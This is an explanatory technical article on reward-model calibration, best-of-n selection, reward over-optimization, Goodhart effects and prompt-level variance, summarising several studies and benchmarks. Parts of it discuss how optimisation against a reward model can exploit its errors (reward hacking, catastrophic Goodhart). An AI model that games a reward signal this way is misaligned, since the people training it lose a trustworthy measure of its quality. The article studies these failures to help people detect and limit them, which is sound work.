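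We can check this on real data using the FineWeb-Edu counts. The 488 pages that scored 4 or more have an average rounded score of 4.01, which is 2.69 above the mean. Multiplying that difference by the calibration slope of 0.87 and adding the mean label gives a predicted average label of 3.65, and the actual average is 3.66. For pages that scored 3 or more, the prediction is 2.90 and the actual average is 3.00.

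The version with selection intensity is less accurate because it also assumes that the scores follow a normal curve. It predicts an average label of only 3.07 for the pages that scored 4 or more, because high scores are more common in that data than under a normal curve. On HelpSteer2's ratings, its predictions would be too high. For the invented model with r = 0.67, it predicts an average label of 4.36 for the top 10 percent, on a scale that ends at 4. If the errors aren't normal, the relation itself can also stop being a straight line among the very highest scores.

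### Regressional Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant separates four ways this can happen. Only one, regressional Goodhart, comes from selection alone. A proxy, such as a score, equals the true goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. For example, height is related to basketball ability, but Garrabrant notes that the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and that a random 7-foot person in their twenties probably wouldn't play as well.

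Garrabrant counts the optimizer's curse as an instance of regressional Goodhart, but regressional Goodhart covers two separate losses. The selected items are worse than their scores suggest, and they are also worse than the best items in the pool. Calibration removes only the first loss. In the example with r = 0.6, the top 1 percent by score have an average label of 1.60, compared with 2.67 for the top 1 percent by label.

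Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four kinds of Goodhart effect and the hardest to avoid, and still advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value. *Whether or Where?* supports this advice for best-of-n by showing that if the errors are normal and unrelated to quality, generating more responses never lowers the expected quality of the winner. The padded answers are a case of what Garrabrant calls causal Goodhart, in which something raises the proxy without raising the goal. That problem goes away if one only samples existing candidates.

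### Which uses depend on the spread

The spread of the scores doesn't affect ordinary best-of-n or keeping a top fraction, but it does affect some variants of best-of-n. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) compares ordinary best-of-n with rules for when to stop generating responses, some of which use the score values as well as the ranks. If such a rule balances the expected rise in score against a penalty for waiting, compressed scores will make it stop too early.

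The number of responses that pass an absolute cut-off depends on the scale of the scores. In the example with r = 0.6, a cut-off of 1.5 keeps 0.6% of the responses if the scores are calibrated, and their average label is 1.69. If the scores are stretched, the same cut-off keeps 6.7%, and their average label is 1.16. A developer who compared only the number of responses that passed might think the model with stretched scores had found more good ones.

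Scale also matters when a developer adds several scores. Suppose response X scores 3.5 for helpfulness and 2.0 for safety, while response Y scores 2.5 and 2.8. X wins by 5.5 to 5.3. If the helpfulness scores were half as far from their mean of 3, X would have 3.25 and Y 2.75, and Y would win by 5.55 to 5.25. Wang and colleagues rescaled the combined score for HelpSteer2, which corrects compression of the total but not of one component relative to another. A calibrated model that predicts safety poorly will give safety scores that vary little, and they should influence the total less because they carry less information. Giving every component the same standard deviation would remove this difference in influence.

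In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward so that the language model doesn't drift too far from its starting point. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − λ × KL

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying every reward by two-thirds has the same effect on the best solution as multiplying λ by 1.5. A developer who changes to a reward model with narrower scores and keeps the same λ will therefore get a more cautious language model. The remedy can be as simple as lowering λ.

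### Why a nearly constant reward trains slowly

Reinforcement learning also depends on how much the rewards differ among the responses the language model produces. Policy gradient methods, the usual kind, make a response more likely if its reward is above the model's current average and less likely if it is below. If all the likely responses have almost the same reward, the rewards give these methods little basis for favoring one over another.

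Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a bound. The time that training needs to raise the average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is over the language model's own responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The proof also rules out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration. The bound applies however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

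To test this, they used the ArmoRM reward model in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training prompts (from 0% to 100%) that were paired with responses from the language model they would then improve. They also made a copy of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but narrowed the spread of its scores. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against each.

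| Reward model | Reward variance | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed copy improved the language model significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even ArmoRM itself improved it more slowly than one of the imperfect models did. Across the reward models, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in ArmoRM's score after one pass was 0.83, and it rose to 0.94 when Razin and colleagues averaged variance with accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of models. With longer training, the imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner and sometimes made the language model worse.

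The squeezed copy would be ideal for best-of-n. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model which ranks every response correctly is always the best choice there, however close together its scores are.

Multiplying every reward by a constant didn't change the trends in their preliminary experiments, so these results don't seem to be a reason to stretch a reward model's scores. They suggest that when rewards barely vary, the training signal from a limited sample of responses is mostly noise, and multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise too. Training depends on how much the rewards vary among one language model's responses to the same prompt, which the spread ratio doesn't measure. A reward model can have a wide spread over a mixed test set and still give nearly the same score to all of those responses, so it can train one language model quickly and another slowly.

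*Prompt replay* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks with right and wrong answers, where the reward is 1 or 0. If a language model answers a question correctly with probability p, the reward variance is p × (1 − p). The variance is 0.25 when the model is right half the time and 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time, so questions of medium difficulty allow the most progress per step.

Reward variance can also become low during training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that a language model can keep giving a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time if that response was much more likely than the best one at the start. Almost all its responses then have the same reward. Scoring the mediocre response too low can speed up learning by steering the model away from it. Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that count a mistake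 according to how much it harms training. These usually predicted the quality of the trained language model better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

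## Why the very highest scores can fail when the rest are sound

The formulas for the gain from selection assume that the average label keeps rising with the score all the way to the top. A reward model can meet that condition for 95% of responses and badly overrate the other 5%. If those 5% have the highest scores, best-of-n mostly picks from them, and generating more responses makes the result worse.

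### How best-of-n weights the scores

A response's quantile, u, is the share of possible responses to the same prompt that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at quantile u. A response at quantile u beats n − 1 random rivals if they all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the winner's average quality is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

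The weight n u^(n−1) is the same everywhere when n is 1 and shifts toward the highest percentiles as n grows. At n = 64, 47% of it lies above the 99th percentile.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) contains an earlier form of this weighting. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues used the weighting in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) to study when best-of-n fails. *Whether or Where?* uses it to test reward models, because one pool of labeled responses gives V(n) for every n up to the size of the pool. Like best-of-n, the test depends only on the order of the scores.

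Suppose Q(u) = u up to the 95th percentile and 0.2 above it, so the top-scored 5% of responses are only as good as those at the 20th percentile. The integral then has two parts, one for winners from the sound 95% and one for winners from the faulty 5%:

V(n) = n / (n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.95^n)

| n | Winners from the faulty 5% | Average quality, V(n) | V(n) without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
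| 1 | 5% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.23 | 0.98 |

With best-of-n sampling, response quality peaks at n = 5. At n = 20, the chosen response is slightly worse than one picked at random, although its reward-model score keeps rising.

The peak comes early because an extra candidate matters only when it beats the current winner. A sixth candidate has a 3.9% chance (0.95^5 × 0.05) of moving the winner across the 95th percentile, where quality drops by 0.75, so the expected loss is 0.029. The rise in quality below that point adds only 0.023. In general, the effect of going from n to n + 1 candidates depends most on the quality curve near the quantile n / (n + 1).

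The overall correlation is a poor test for this fault because it counts every response equally, and 95% of them are in the right order. If each response's quality were exactly Q(u), the correlation between quantile and quality would still be 0.82. A model with ordinary noise at every score could have the same correlation, yet the average quality of its top-scoring response could rise with every extra candidate. If the fault covered only the top 1%, the correlation would be 0.96 and the calibration slope, using u as the score, would be 0.95. The average quality of the top-scoring response would still peak at 0.83 with 11 candidates, then fall to 0.61 with 64 and 0.26 with 256.

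Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns that quality can follow as n grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Quality can also change direction more than once, although they state that this is impossible for any bounded measure of quality. For example, suppose Q is 0 for the bottom half of scores, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.2 from there to the 99th, and 1 above that. V(n) then rises to 0.69 at n = 4, falls to 0.44 at n = 25 and rises again to 0.94 at n = 256.

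*Whether or Where?* proves that V(n) has no more turning points than Q(u). If Q never falls, neither does V. If Q has a single peak, a developer can safely stop at the first n where another candidate doesn't help. An average over many prompts may have several turning points, since easy and hard prompts can peak at different places.

### Reward over-optimization

Researchers call this rise and fall reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying people for the labels. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment and label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, selected responses with the smaller models, and checked the winners with the large one. As n grew, the large model's score for the winners first rose and then fell.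 The gain over a random response followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1) / n)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and ordinary sampling. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gains continued to larger values of d.

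They also argued that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because more selection is never harmful under such noise. They attributed most of the fall to what Garrabrant's taxonomy calls extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

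More training data delays the fall in quality, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model, then used them to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak quality from best-of-n selection rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by a factor of only 1.4. For their smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as its square root (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

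One theory limits the useful KL divergence to about the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. For best-of-n sampling, that divergence is close to ln n − 1, so ten times as many relevant comparisons would justify an n up to about ten times as large.

### How the errors decide the outcome

Suppose half of all responses are good (quality 1), the other half are bad (quality 0), and the score is the quality plus a random error. A response with a very high score is either a good one with a large error or a bad one with an error one unit larger. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer the larger error is. In the first three rows below, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and don't depend on quality.

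| Errors | Chance that a response is good, score 2 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 86% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Normal, SD 2 for bad and 1 for good responses | 67% | 45% | 2% | about 0% |

With normal errors, each extra unit of error reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last, so the odds that the response is good grow as e^(score − 0.5). Best-of-n keeps improving as n grows, but more and more slowly.

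A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal distribution. Each extra unit of error is rarer by the same factor, here about 4.1, so the odds stay at 4.1 to 1 however high the score goes, and best-of-n reaches a plateau.

If a reward model's errors follow a Student-t distribution with few degrees of freedom, the tails are heavy, so enormous errors are only slightly rarer than slightly smaller ones. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and the chance that the response is good returns to 50%, the average for all responses. As n grows, best-of-n improves at first and then loses those gains. With 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, the best n is about 5, 11 and 23 respectively, and it hardly depends on the size of the errors.

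In the last row, the errors are normally distributed but vary most for bad responses. Nearly all the extreme scores therefore belong to bad responses, so when n is large enough, picking the highest-scoring response is worse than picking one at random. This could happen if some wrong answers are obviously wrong and others are very convincing.

*Whether or Where?* proves that these four outcomes hold for any bounded measure of quality and checks them by simulation, with up to 512 candidates. When the errors followed a Student-t distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, quality eventually fell as the number of candidates grew, at every correlation tested between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. A higher correlation only made the fall later and smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the later loss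 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. In a simulation with larger errors for bad responses, quality fell by 0.60 standard deviations between 32 and 512 candidates, even though the scores had a correlation of 0.8 with quality and ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

A test on a limited pool of responses cannot rule out a fall in best-of-n quality at a larger n. If two reward models differ only in the top-scored 0.1% of responses, their results with 32 candidates differ by at most 3.2% of the range of quality. As n grows, even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors eventually brings best-of-n quality back to the average, and this happens at a larger n when the share is smaller.

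In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find the same division between light and heavy tails in reinforcement learning. They prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, the usual KL penalty may give no protection, because a language model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while its responses are no better than before training. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

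Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, and the language model learns to give a response with a reward of 1,000,000 once in every 100,000 responses. Its average reward rises by 10, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.0003. If the chance of an error fell as e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10, the same as best-of-n with 60,000 candidates.

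Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for keeping every response that scores above a cut-off. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of the kept responses returns to the overall average as the cut-off rises. If the errors have tails lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, this average grows without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined real reward models. The scores that Starling-RM-7B gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. An automated search for text with extreme rewards found nothing that a language model could easily exploit. They take these results as evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed, and they say that errors and quality are probably not independent in practice.

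### Failures on real responses

*Whether or Where?* looks for real failures in PPE, a public dataset for evaluating reward models. PPE covers five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science questions, exam questions from many subjects, Python programming and following explicit instructions. Each task has about 510 prompts, with 32 responses to each prompt. Four language models wrote the responses, and every response is either correct or incorrect. The paper tests 13 trained reward models on each task, which gives 65 combinations of model and task.

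The main measure is the tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among the four top-scored responses to each prompt, minus the share among all 32. A negative value means the top four are correct less often than the full set. The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all in programming.

| Reward model, programming task | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (percentage points) | Best n | Accuracy lost between the best n and n = 32 (points) |
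|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Predicting ratings directly doesn't prevent this failure. Nemotron-340B, the regression model that Nvidia trained on HelpSteer2, does best at n = 1, so a random response is more likely to be correct than the one it scores highest. Only Eurus-RM-7B clearly improves and then declines, and it peaks at two candidates.

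All six models rank pairs of programs little better than a coin flip, or worse, so their faults are not limited to the highest scores. An ordinary accuracy test on programming would have exposed them. The incorrect programs among their top four are about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to have valid syntax and a description of what the function does. These features may make wrong answers more convincing, but the comparison doesn't show that they caused the high scores.

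The results also depend on which language model wrote the responses. Eurus-RM-7B has a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on those by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five reward models is also positive for some writers and negative for others. A developer who measures the tail on one language model's responses can't assume that the result holds for another's.

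The clearest failure among the highest scores appeared when the input format changed. The researchers generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with a reward model from the Tulu 3 project. Given each question with its answer, the model ranked 74% of pairs correctly, and quality showed no reliable fall. Given the answer alone, as if a user had written it, accuracy peaked at four candidates and fell 6.0 points by 256. The highest-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3.1 points less often than average. Replacing the question with a note that it had been omitted, while keeping the usual format, removed the reliable fall, so the format is a likelier cause than the missing question.

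### What capping n gains

A simple remedy for a faulty tail is to generate fewer candidates. *Whether or Where?* splits the prompts for each combination of reward model and task into halves. If the tail excess in one half is negative, the number of candidates, n, that worked best there becomes the cap for the other half. Otherwise n stays at 32. A cap of 1 means the developer no longer uses the reward model for that task. For the six failing combinations, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over always using 32 candidates. The gain was statistically reliable for Eurus-RM-7B, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B. Over all 65 combinations, it averaged only 0.85 points, because most models had no fault to correct.

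Soft best-of-n instead keeps all the candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so a small λ gives lower-scored responses a real chance. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with scores that matched true quality except in the top 5%, where quality fell as the score rose. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n. On the six failing combinations in PPE, a version that uses ranks instead of raw scores gained 9.2 points, the same as the cap.

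Both remedies need labeled responses to choose n or λ. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* finds that best-of-n is open to the same failure even when success is measured by win rate, which comes from comparing pairs of responses. It also offers a modified version that provably avoids the failure.

### Whether the shape of the scores gives a warning

Labels are expensive, so a developer might hope to find a faulty tail from the scores alone. *Whether or Where?* compares three possible warning signs on the 130 halves of the PPE data. In nine of them, eight of which were in programming, capping n gave a reliable gain on the other half. A warning sign's AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that it ranks a random one of those nine above a random one of the other 121, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

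| Warning sign | Needs labels? | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tail excess | Yes | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low accuracy in ranking pairs | Yes | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the top scores | No | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The spread of a reward model's top scores doesn't show whether those scores are accurate. If you swapped the labels of the good and bad responses in the top 1 percent, the scores would keep the same mean, standard deviation and tail, but the quality of the selected responses could be completely different. For example, Kwa and colleagues found that Starling-RM-7B's scores looked light-tailed on ordinary chat responses. Its highest scores for programs, however, were worse than random.

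The tail audit doesn't clearly beat ordinary rank accuracy. The difference in AUC is 0.012, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.042, and nine positive cases are too few to tell which is better. The simulation that ranked 83% of pairs correctly shows that rank accuracy can miss a fault at the top, but this didn't happen in any of the 65 real combinations. With 32 responses per prompt, the data could hardly have shown a fault confined to the top 1 percent. The audit's practical advantage is that it also shows which values of n are at risk.

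*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how it selects responses to the shape of the score distribution. It rescales scores to run from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the highest ones gather near 1. If many responses score close to 1, it selects cautiously, with weights that rise linearly with the score. If high scores are rare, it uses weights that rise exponentially, which is closer to ordinary best-of-n. Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed, whereas Kwa and colleagues use the term for rare but enormous values.

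Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n eventually lost quality, and a method that was always cautious stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than the cautious method and avoided the decline seen in the other two. Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate of the tail's shape is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates.

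This doesn't contradict the poor result for the spread of the top scores. The theory behind Best-of-Tails takes the reward model's average error as given and uses the shape to work out how strongly selection would magnify it. Shape can therefore help decide how cautious to be, but it can't show whether the top scores are wrong. The two approaches also haven't been compared directly, because Best-of-Tails needs a known maximum score and the PPE scores don't have one.

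Unlike best-of-n, Best-of-Tails depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.8, and the next is 0.6. The method averages ln(0.4 / 0.1) and ln(0.4 / 0.2) to get 1.04. If every score were half as large, it would get 0.20. This average sets a caution parameter that runs from 1 (exponential weights) to 2 (linear weights). With the setting from one of Hsu and colleagues' experiments, halving the scores would lower the parameter from 1.91 to 1.66. Compressing the scores would therefore make the method less cautious, even though the reward model's ranking and any fault at the top of it were unchanged.

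## Comparing scores within one prompt and across prompts

Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, while pooled selection and absolute cut-offs compare responses to different prompts. A reward model can be good at one kind of comparison and bad at the other. A developer can miss this difference if they compute the spread ratio, the correlation and the calibration slope on a single pool of responses to many prompts.

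### Splitting the variance

Scores in such a pool vary because average scores differ between prompts and because responses to the same prompt get different scores. The law of total variance separates these two parts by treating each prompt as a group, and the variance of the labels splits the same way. In this invented example, two prompts have two responses each, and the same scores are paired with two possible sets of labels.

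| Prompt | Response | Score | Labels if prompts are alike | Labels if responses are alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the two prompts are alike, each has one bad response and one good one. If the responses to each prompt are alike, both responses to prompt 1 are bad and both responses to prompt 2 are good.

The pooled statistics are the same either way. The labels have a standard deviation of 1 and the scores 0.71. The correlation and the spread ratio are both 0.71, so the calibration slope is 1. The model is also fully calibrated on the pool, because responses scored 1, 2 and 3 have average labels of 1, 2 and 3. The variances, however, are quite different:

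| Variance | Between prompts | Within prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Labels if prompts are alike | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Labels if responses are alike | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the prompts are alike, the scores vary too much between prompts and too little within them. For example, the better of two responses to a prompt might be labeled two points higher but scored only one point higher. If the responses to each prompt are alike, the scores vary too much within prompts and too little between them.

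Best-of-n with two candidates per prompt picks B and D, whose average score is 2.5. If the prompts are alike, their average label is 3, which is higher than the scores predict. If the responses are alike, their average label is 2, no better than picking at random.

The pooled slope looks right because it is a weighted average:

pooled slope = (between-prompt score variance × between-prompt slope + within-prompt score variance × within-prompt slope) / total score variance

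In the example, the two weights are equal and the slopes are 0 and 2 in either order, so the average is 1 in both cases.

### The split in real ratings

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much of the variance in helpfulness lies between prompts, for human ratings and for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Share of variance between prompts | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
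| Human ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Six reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |

The estimate of variation between prompts subtracts the variance that prompt averages would show by chance, so it can fall slightly below zero. In HelpSteer2, two responses to the same prompt have ratings no more alike than two responses to different prompts.

A larger between-prompt share of variance for the scores than for the ratings isn't proof of a fault, because the share also rises when a model can't tell apart the responses to one prompt. It is better to compare the variances after converting the scores to the rating scale, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did by fitting a straight line on other prompts. On HelpSteer, the between-prompt variance was 0.09 to 0.16 for the converted scores and 0.22 for the ratings, so the scores varied less, as a good predictor's should. On HelpSteer2, it was 0.13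 to 0.19 for the converted scores and roughly zero for the ratings. The scores there seem to vary too much, although the interval for the ratings reaches 0.16.

Their published regressions and variance shares are enough to work out both slopes for a model whose pooled slope is 1:

| Calibration slope after a pooled fit | Between prompts | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
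| HelpSteer2 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.4 to 2.1 |

All six models show the same pattern on both sets. Calibrating them on pooled ratings would produce scores that exaggerate the differences between prompts and understate the differences between answers to the same prompt. The within-prompt slopes on HelpSteer2 may be especially high because its raters graded the two responses one after the other, which encourages contrast.

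### When the prompts produce the agreement

Agreement pooled across prompts can also make a model look better at best-of-n than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The correlation between GPT-5's ratings and the dataset's reference scores was 0.47 over the whole pool but 0.27 within prompts. About 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts, so much of the pooled agreement was about which prompts had good answers.

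Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. If scores and quality followed a normal curve with no ties, that percentage would equal the within-prompt correlation, which was 27%. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs it rated were tied, which probably explains much of the difference.

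Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, also had a higher correlation when prompts were pooled than within prompts. Landesberg corrected their scores with isotonic regression, which preserves their order. This raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but left the gain from best-of-four almost unchanged. Adding deliberately bad responses to the main test raised GPT-5's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at separating similar responses.

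### Training on the right prompt averages

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's Poolwise protocol tests selection across prompts directly. A developer supplies a pool of responses, their scores, independent quality labels, the number of responses to keep and a rule for breaking ties that ignores the labels. The protocol keeps the highest-scored responses and reports their average label. It separately reports how often the scores put two responses to the same prompt in the right order. It estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping over prompts.

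They used it to test whether learning each prompt's average label helps a reward model select better responses. Over the responses to one prompt, the mean squared error is the square of the average difference between score and label, plus the variance of that difference.

They trained models under three conditions:

- **Correct means:** the ordinary squared error, with both parts.
- **Permuted means:** the average label in the first part comes from another prompt.
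- **Omitted means:** the loss has no first part, so the model learns only how the responses to a prompt differ from each other.

The permuted condition tests whether a gain comes from the right averages or merely from having some target for the average. The experiment used Qwen3 models of two sizes, trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, with five random seeds per condition. The evaluation kept the top-scored 30 percent of 4,492 responses to 1,123 new prompts.

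| Parameters | Prompt means | Average label of kept responses | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 3.20 | 74.2% |

At 1.7 billion parameters, training on the correct means gained 0.12 rating points over omitting them, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.16. The gain was between 0.10 and 0.12 in the other three comparisons, and training on the correct means did better with every seed. Random selection would have given 2.85 and sorting by the labels themselves 3.81, so 0.12 is about an eighth of the difference between them.

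The models trained without prompt averages had the highest pair accuracy at both sizes, but they selected worse responses than the models with correct means. Their lead in accuracy was under one point, so this is weak evidence of a trade-off between pair accuracy and pooled selection. Still, a developer choosing by pair accuracy would have picked the wrong model for pooled selection.

The correct means also gave the best result when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on pairs from HelpSteer2 and selected responses from HelpSteer's validation set. At the larger size, the selected responses averaged 3.22 with correct means, 3.14 with permuted means, 3.16 with no means and 3.04 for a model trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry rule. This experiment is harder to interpret because the model with correct means also ranked pairs best.

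### Subtracting each prompt's average score

If differences between prompts were mostly noise, removing them would improve pooled selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. For each prompt, they had two small language models write twelve more responses, then subtracted the average score of those twelve from the scores of the rated ones. This can't change the order of the responses to a prompt, so best-of-n would choose the same ones.

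Pooled selection got worse for all six reward models after the subtraction. The average label of the top 30 percent had been between 3.20 and 3.33, and it fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was largest for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, where half of the kept responses changed. The new responses had an average label of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced, so the overall average fell by 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33 points.

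Skywork's model learned from comparisons, which don't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores. Its prompt averages could therefore have been arbitrary, but they evidently carried information about quality. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) also finds that average rewards per prompt are predictable, and calls this somewhat surprising. It suggests that a single scale across prompts may help reward models generalize, because they see many prompts with only a few responses each. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

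Most of the six models' shortfall on HelpSteer came from taking the wrong number of responses from each prompt. Choosing those numbers perfectly, while keeping each model's order within prompts, would have raised the average label by 0.36 to 0.48. Correcting the order as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06. Both estimates treat single ratings as correct, so they include some rater noise.

Two prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse responses after the subtraction. All six reward models did the same on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow checkable instructions. The share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, the losses were smaller, and ArmoRM and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM showed no clear change.

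On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average score of each prompt's two rated responses from each response's score. The kept responses were less often the worse of their pair, but their average label still fell by 0.01 to 0.24, even though HelpSteer2's ratings hardly differ between prompts. Two responses are probably too few to estimate a prompt's typical score well.

Selecting on raw scores favors prompts that already have good answers. On HelpSteer, the subtraction took 29 to 102 of the 454 places away from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses. A developer who wants training data on difficult prompts may therefore prefer to keep some responses from every prompt, even if this lowers the average label. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a small language model on each kind of selection, they could not detect a difference between the results.

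### Whether a cut-off carries over

An absolute cut-off depends on scores meaning the same thing on new prompts and in new datasets. For each of the six models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30 percent of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same cut-offs kept 26 to 35 percent of the responses to the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the models and about 32 percent for the sixth.

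The average label of the kept responses changed much less than their number. It was 3.17 to 3.34 on the other half of HelpSteer and 3.19 to 3.39 on HelpSteer2. But 3.4 to 8.5 percent of the responses kept on HelpSteer2 had labels below 2, compared with at most 3.1 percent on HelpSteer. A developer who reuses a cut-off should therefore check both the share of responses it keeps and the labels of a sample of them.

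In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to make scores comparable across prompts by training on users' reactions to responses in real conversations, graded from 1 to 4. On 948 responses to different requests, their model separated satisfied from dissatisfied users better than several models trained on comparisons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included the 8-billion-parameter version in their HelpSteer test. The 30 percent of responses it scored highest had an average label of 3.24, within the range of the other six models, so training for comparable scores gave it no visible advantage there.

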